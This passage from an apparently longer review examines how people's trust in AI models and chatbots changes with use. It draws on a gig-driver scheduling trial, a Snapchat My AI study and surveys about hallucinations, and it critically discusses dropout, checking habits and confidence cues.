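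That caution made sense, because participants were wrong 45% of the time when they were at least 90% confident in an answer. When they disagreed with the model, they therefore had little basis for telling which of them was mistaken. They couldn't use agreement in place of feedback either, because every model agreed with them equally often. An accountant who asks an assistant about bookkeeping is better able to spot its errors.

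The consequences of following advice are much weaker evidence of its quality than seeing the right answer. Suppose a job application succeeds 20% of the time with good advice and 10% of the time with bad advice. Four rejections are then only 1.6 times as likely after bad advice as after good. Someone who began 80% sure that the assistant's advice was good should still be about 71% sure afterward. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, four bad results showed that the assistant had been wrong every time.

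*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey-based study of tools that flag doubtful chatbot answers, found that people most often check answers by searching online, reading the sources the chatbot provides or seeing what other internet users have said. In the study, 38.9% said that high stakes prompt them to double-check, but people didn't verify answers consistently or systematically.

Users who check an assistant's answer can also reach the wrong conclusion. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Those who consulted another AI tended to answer more accurately, but those who used ordinary web search did not. Searching may still have helped, since people may have searched most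 when they were struggling. But a user who searches and ends up with the wrong answer could come to trust the assistant less even though it was right.

### How trust reduces checking

Checking an assistant's answers takes time, and the better its record, the less likely the next check is to find an error. Users therefore have good reason to check less as their trust grows, but they then collect less evidence about whether that trust is still justified.

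Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, study this trade-off with a mathematical model of users and AI developers. Developers can sell a safe product or save money by selling an unsafe one, and users decide whether to adopt it and how often to pay for a check. The model defines trust as checking less, so the link between the two is an assumption, not a result. One type of user checks every round until the product has been safe three times in a row, then checks a quarter of the time, and goes back to checking every round after finding a problem.

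In a simulation with weak penalties for unsafe products, developers kept their products safe as long as checking them took away little of the user's benefit. When checking took away a quarter of the benefit of a safe product, most users stopped checking. Developers then switched to unsafe products, and users eventually abandoned them. The model concerns developers' incentives, so it doesn't predict how people react to individual wrong answers.

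Its rule for checking does show how trust can delay the discovery of errors. Suppose an assistant that has always been right starts getting one answer in five wrong, perhaps because the user has moved to a harder subject. On average, a user who checks every answer will find the first error after five answers, while one who checks a quarter of them will need 20.

The evidence that trust makes real users check answers less is mixed. Yazan and colleagues found that people who already trusted chatbots were less likely to check the answers elsewhere, and that personal attitudes affected checking more than the properties of the answer did. Some participants checked regardless of the question, while others trusted the chatbot by default. The people with the most trust were therefore the least likely to discover that it was misplaced. However, the researchers paid participants per question, which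 gave participants little reason to spend time checking, and people with more to lose might behave differently.

A survey of 153 frequent chatbot users seems to contradict this. In *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026), 67% said they double-check information before acting on it, and checking had almost no correlation with trust (*r* = 0.01). Pyae concludes that checking can be a habit compatible with trust.

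However, the result depends on five respondents who gave the same answer to all ten scaled questions, which pushes any correlation upwards. Without them, the correlation was −0.12, which is still not statistically significant but points towards less checking among people with more trust. The survey also measured each attitude with a single question. People may overstate how often they check, so the browser records are better evidence of what they do. Neither study followed the same users for long enough to see whether they check less as their trust grows.

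Hedges complicate the problem because they affect which answers people check. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers. It states 80 of them plainly, and 90% of those are right. It hedges the other 20, and 60% of those are right. Each group then contains eight errors. A user checks half of the hedged answers but only 5% of the plain ones.

| | Plain answers | Hedged answers |
|---|---|---|
| Given | 80 | 20 |
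| Wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Checked | 4 | 10 |
| Errors found, on average | 0.4 | 4 |

There is about a two in three chance that all four confident answers this user checks are right, which would make the assistant's confident answers look perfect. Only about 69% of all the answers the user checks would be right, although the assistant's real accuracy is 84%. The user could therefore end up trusting the confident answers too much and the assistant as a whole too little. To learn how often the confident answers are wrong, the user would have to check more of them, even when they see no reason for doubt.

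## Days and weeks of use outside the laboratory

People who use an AI tool at work or at home can give up on it, which participants in a short experiment rarely do. In a 2024 field trial, 51 ride-hailing and delivery drivers in four US cities used an AI tool to plan their shifts, then worked for real pay. They had two weeks to complete seven days of use. Of the 51 drivers, 34 reached the seventh day, and the analysis of daily trust covers 33 of those.

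### Four displays of expected earnings

Each driver entered the hours they could work and a target, either a maximum number of hours or a minimum income. The tool then showed an hourly table of the week with the recommended hours highlighted in blue. The display had four versions. The trust scores below are on a five-point scale and come from a questionnaire drivers answered after seeing their first schedule but before using it.

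| Display | What the driver saw | Drivers | Trust before use | Reached day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Average earnings expected in each hour | 13 | 3.34 | 6 (46%) |
| Daily | Hourly averages and an average total for each day | 14 | 3.63 | 10 (71%) |
| Ranges | Averages with a pessimistic and an optimistic figure, including for single hours | 12 | 4.18 | 7 (58%) |
| Ranges and hedges | The same kind of ranges, with added wording that signalled doubt | 12 | 3.37 | 11 (92%) |

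A range is a confidence cue, because a wide one signals that the tool is unsure. An early prototype gave $593 for an average week, $152 for a bad one and $1,135 for a good one. Labels like these don't specify how often a bad week should happen, so drivers can't check whether the range is calibrated. The researchers meant the hedges to make drivers think about why an estimate might be wrong, for instance because it was based on other drivers with different habits. The group that saw daily totals got extra detail but no information about uncertainty, so it helps show whether detail alone raises trust.

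Before using the tool, drivers who saw ranges trusted it 0.85 points more than those with the plain display (*p* = 0.028) and 0.82 points more than those who saw ranges with hedges (*p* = 0.037). The confidence heuristic would predict the opposite of the first result, since the plain display seemed more certain. Drivers may have liked the ranges because they could plan with them. All four interviewees who had seen ranges appreciated them, and one, who always earned more than the average figure, treated that figure as a minimum.

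But the evidence for such a strong first impression is weak. Four displays allow six pairwise comparisons, and strictly correcting for all six raises the smaller *p*-value to about 0.17. The groups also differed slightly in how much the drivers needed the money. Drivers who said a minimum income was important to them trusted the tool more before using it, and adjusting for this reduces the advantage of ranges from 0.85 to 0.75 points.

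### Did the effect of the display fade?

After the seventh day, the researchers found no significant differences in trust between the displays. The trial was too small by then to show whether the initial 0.85-point advantage had worn off with experience, because the comparison between ranges and the plain display was down to seven drivers against six. Judging by the spread of the initial ratings, a comparison of that size would have had only about a 30% chance of detecting the advantage even if all of it had lasted.

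The questionnaires also changed. Before use, drivers rated, among other things, whether the recommendations were as good as an experienced driver's. At the end, they rated whether the schedule had been misleading or had harmed their earnings, and one of the five items counted towards trust was whether they had become familiar with the tool. Subtracting a group's starting score from its final score therefore doesn't measure how much its trust changed.

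The daily ratings in between are slight evidence against fading. Trust rose about 0.10 points a day faster with ranges than with the plain display, which would add up to 0.6 points between the first day and the seventh. The difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). Like the final ratings, these are less reliable because nearly half of the drivers with ranges left before the end.

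### Trust rose, but not because the estimates were right

Across all displays, drivers who stayed for the week trusted the tool more as the days went by. At the end of each day they also said whether they had earned about what the tool had estimated. The researchers fitted a model in which the effect of an accurate estimate could change over time. In points on the trust scale, that effect on day *d* was

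0.415 − 0.121 × *d*.

On the first day, trust was therefore about 0.3 points higher among drivers who found the estimate accurate than among the rest. By the fourth day the difference had disappeared. For day seven the formula gives a difference of −0.4 points, meaning that drivers would trust the tool less when they found it accurate. The formula is a straight line, which probably exaggerates the change at the end of the week, when the two groups' ratings largely overlapped. The researchers conclude more cautiously that trust came to depend less on perceived accuracy.

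In the same model, the general rise in trust came mainly from days when drivers didn't judge the estimate accurate. Trust rose by 0.13 points on each of those days, and by about 0.01 on each day when they did judge it accurate. This would be odd if trust were a running tally of right and wrong answers.

Part of the explanation may be how the study defined inaccurate estimates. If the estimate was $150, a driver who earned $200 was put in the same category as one who earned $100, even though the first had little reason to be disappointed. The category also included drivers who weren't sure. The daily trust score may also have measured habit more than trust. It averaged drivers' answers about whether the schedule was easy to follow, whether it gave all the information they needed, and whether they had followed it when unsure. Drivers could have found the schedule easier to follow on the sixth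 day than on the first without believing its estimates more.

Drivers also had trouble judging how accurate the tool had been. Their earnings depended on which rides they accepted and on surges in demand, as some of them pointed out, so a bad day was weak evidence against the tool. In interviews after the trial, most couldn't remember whether their earnings had differed much from the estimates until the interviewer pressed them.

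Early experiences may still have mattered. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said the results of the first day or two affected how willing they were to follow the schedule for the rest of the trial. This fits the laboratory finding that early errors reduce reliance more than late ones, but the evidence from the trial is only three people's memories.

### Staying with a tool one doesn't trust

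Before use, drivers who saw ranges with hedges had almost as little trust as those who saw the plain display. During the week, their average trust and stated reliance stayed below those of drivers who saw ranges alone. Yet all but one of the drivers who saw hedges completed the week, the best retention of any group.

The researchers conclude that the hedges undid the benefit of the ranges. Besides the difference before use, their main evidence is whether drivers on day six planned to rely on the tool more the next day (scored 1), about the same (0) or less (−1). The average was 0.71 with ranges alone and −0.18 with ranges and hedges. In a single comparison, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But six pairs of displays over a week make about 40 comparisons, and the probability of at least one such gap arising by chance is roughly one in five.

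Dropout could create the whole pattern. Suppose twelve drivers get ranges, another twelve get ranges with hedges, and the wording makes no difference to anyone's trust. In each group, seven drivers rate the tool 4.2 and five doubters rate it 3.0, so both groups average 3.7. If all five doubters leave the first group and only one leaves the second, the remaining drivers will average 4.2 with ranges and 3.8 with hedges, and the hedged display will look worse for trust because it kept more of the doubters.

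No analysis of the remaining drivers can recover the missing ratings. In this example, the five who left the first group could have given any score from 1 to 5 at the end, so the full group's average could be anywhere from 2.9 to 4.5. The second group is missing one driver, so its average could be anywhere from 3.5 to 3.9. Either group could therefore have the higher average.

The researchers knew about this problem and counted leaving as low reliance, so a driver who didn't complete the next day's activities also scored −1. This scoring helps in an analysis that includes everyone, but not in the averages for drivers who completed the week, which exclude anyone who left. Those averages therefore show the highest reliance for the display with ranges, although five of its twelve drivers had stopped.

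The hedges themselves could also have kept drivers using the tool. Ranges produced the highest expectations, and some drivers may have left when the tool didn't meet them. One interviewee, who hadn't seen ranges himself, thought that a driver shown $12 to $18 an hour would be disappointed by $14. A driver who had read that the figures were uncertain might be less impressed at first but also less disappointed later. If so, drivers with lower initial trust would be more likely to keep using the tool.

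A third possible explanation is chance. If the displays made no difference, retention would be at least this uneven across four groups of 12 to 14 people about one time in ten. Staying in the trial also doesn't show that a driver relied on the tool. The researchers paid drivers in instalments, so someone could ignore the schedule, fill in the survey and collect the money. The researchers couldn't reach the drivers who had left, so nobody knows how many left because they distrusted the estimates and how many were just busy.

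Dropout also affects the general rise in trust. The 33 drivers in that analysis were the same people throughout, so the rise wasn't caused by a change in who answered, but they were also the ones who chose to continue. If half of all drivers had gained trust and stayed while the other half had lost as much and left, the remaining drivers would show a rise even though average trust across all drivers hadn't changed.

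Even in the available ratings, trust and reliance were only weakly correlated (about 0.3). The researchers also report that reliance weakened over the days, but that decline is their model's estimate for a trust score of zero, which the scale doesn't allow. At the average trust score, the implied change in reliance is close to zero. Drivers with high trust became slightly more inclined to rely on the tool over the week, and those with low trust slightly less.

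### Four weeks with My AI

*Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots* (Landerberg, Flatmo and Said, 2026) followed 27 Swedish and Norwegian adults, in their twenties or aged 30, who had little experience with My AI, a chatbot based on GPT models inside the messaging app Snapchat. Participants used it however they liked for four weeks in 2024 and answered open questions after the first week, midway and at the end. Twenty-five of them completed all three surveys, so the results are less likely to leave out people who doubted the chatbot.

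Their trust changed in different directions. Some found the chatbot more natural to use after a month and discovered new purposes for it. Others grew more critical as they noticed inaccurate answers, advertising or a lack of transparency, and several said they would stop using it after the study because of concerns about trust. People like these would probably have dropped out of the gig-driver trial, and the average for those who remained would have gone up.

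Participants' expectations affected how they reacted to My AI. Those who treated it as a search tool were often disappointed, while those who treated it as something to chat with were more tolerant of imprecise answers.

Participants could also check the chatbot's answers more easily for some uses than for others. One cooked a carbonara from its recipe and was delighted with it. Another would use it only for inspiration and ideas, because there was no way to verify what it said. Good experiences with recipes apparently didn't persuade people to rely on it for facts, which seems sensible, since they couldn't check a claim about science as easily as they could taste a dish.

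The study gives little information about confidence cues because Landerberg and colleagues didn't vary how sure My AI sounded or record which of its answers were right. They recruited participants through their personal and professional networks. They also asked repeatedly about risk and privacy, which may have prompted some of the worries that participants reported.

### What people remember about hallucinations

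A simpler way to study long-term use is to ask people to look back on it. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people online, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about their experience with ChatGPT. Among the 187 who used language models, 49% said that hallucinations (false answers that sound plausible) had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a slight loss and 31% a significant one.

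The 49% of respondents who answered "unchanged" are weak evidence that about half of users keep their trust after encountering a hallucination, because only 68% said they had ever encountered one. Of the rest, 18% said they hadn't and 14% weren't sure. If everyone in those two groups answered "unchanged", they would account for 32 of the 49 percentage points, and only a quarter of the people who had encountered a hallucination would have kept their trust intact. If all the "unchanged" answers came from people who had encountered one, the figure would be 72%. The published percentages are compatible with anything in between.

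The 31% who reported a significant loss of trust are also a mixed group. The survey included an example of a hallucination, and at least two respondents seem to have lost trust as soon as they read it. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. Others said their trust had declined gradually over a long period of use. Learning that an assistant sometimes invents facts can evidently make a user doubt all its past answers, even the correct ones, but this differs from losing trust after coming across an error.

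Another limit of recall is that people can report only the hallucinations they noticed, and they can't reliably say how far their trust fell or how long it took to recover. In laboratory studies, people have regained much of their lost trust within a few answers, so a user whose trust dipped for a week last spring could honestly say that it was unchanged. The drivers struggled to remember how their earnings compared with estimates even though they were thinking back over days rather than months.

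People who quit are missing from this survey too. Some 79% of respondents used language models at least weekly, and someone who gave up on ChatGPT after a bad error would be less likely to answer a survey about using it. The same applies to a study by Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), which combined diaries, chat transcripts and interviews to study trust among 24 people who often used AI for emotional support. These methods record experiences closer to when they happen than a single survey does, but people who often use a chatbot for support have mostly found it worth returning to.

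People can describe well how they have adapted. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 11% said they consciously adjusted their trust to the situation. One respondent trusted an answer completely when an error wouldn't matter, and at 70% to 80% when it had to be right. Some went back to ordinary web searches for information, and a few used the assistant as much as before but with more suspicion. A single rating of trust might fall only slightly for someone who had stopped using ChatGPT for university essays but still asked it for shopping advice every day.

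Self-reports of checking are harder to believe. Thirty-eight percent of respondents said they always verified ChatGPT's answers, and another 51% said they did so selectively. An industry survey that the researchers cite found that fewer than a third of users regularly verify AI-generated content. The two surveys asked different people different questions. Respondents to the first had also just been reading about hallucinations, which could have made them feel they should report checking. Some said they checked everything, then admitted to trusting summaries without checking them.

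Respondents didn't describe how sure the false answers had sounded, but several asked for a confidence score, and one proposed that ChatGPT show how confidently it had produced each result. A study would need to follow them to show whether they would still use such a score after a few months.

### What a field record would need to contain

Chat logs don't depend on users' memories, but they often lack the user's history. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) points out that WildChat, a large public collection of real conversations, doesn't retain people's full conversational histories or show how their use develops over longer periods. A researcher can see that someone questioned a hedged answer, but not how many hedged answers that person had seen before. Users who know that researchers will read their conversations may also behave differently.

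Apps that people use for work can provide longer records. *AI, Belief Calibration, and Human Decision-Making*, a registered field experiment with taxi drivers, uses app data to measure how often drivers click on AI recommendations and use new features, and compares the data with what drivers believed at the start. Clicks are better evidence of reliance than the gig drivers' stated intentions for the next day, and an app can keep recording clicks after a driver stops answering surveys.

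Such a record could show whether a confidence cue gains or loses influence only if it included the confidence displayed with each recommendation, what the driver did and the outcome. The analysis would also have to keep drivers who stop using the recommendations, counting their use as zero from that day on. In the gig-driver trial, that would have meant comparing all 51 drivers on day seven instead of the 33 or 34 who remained.
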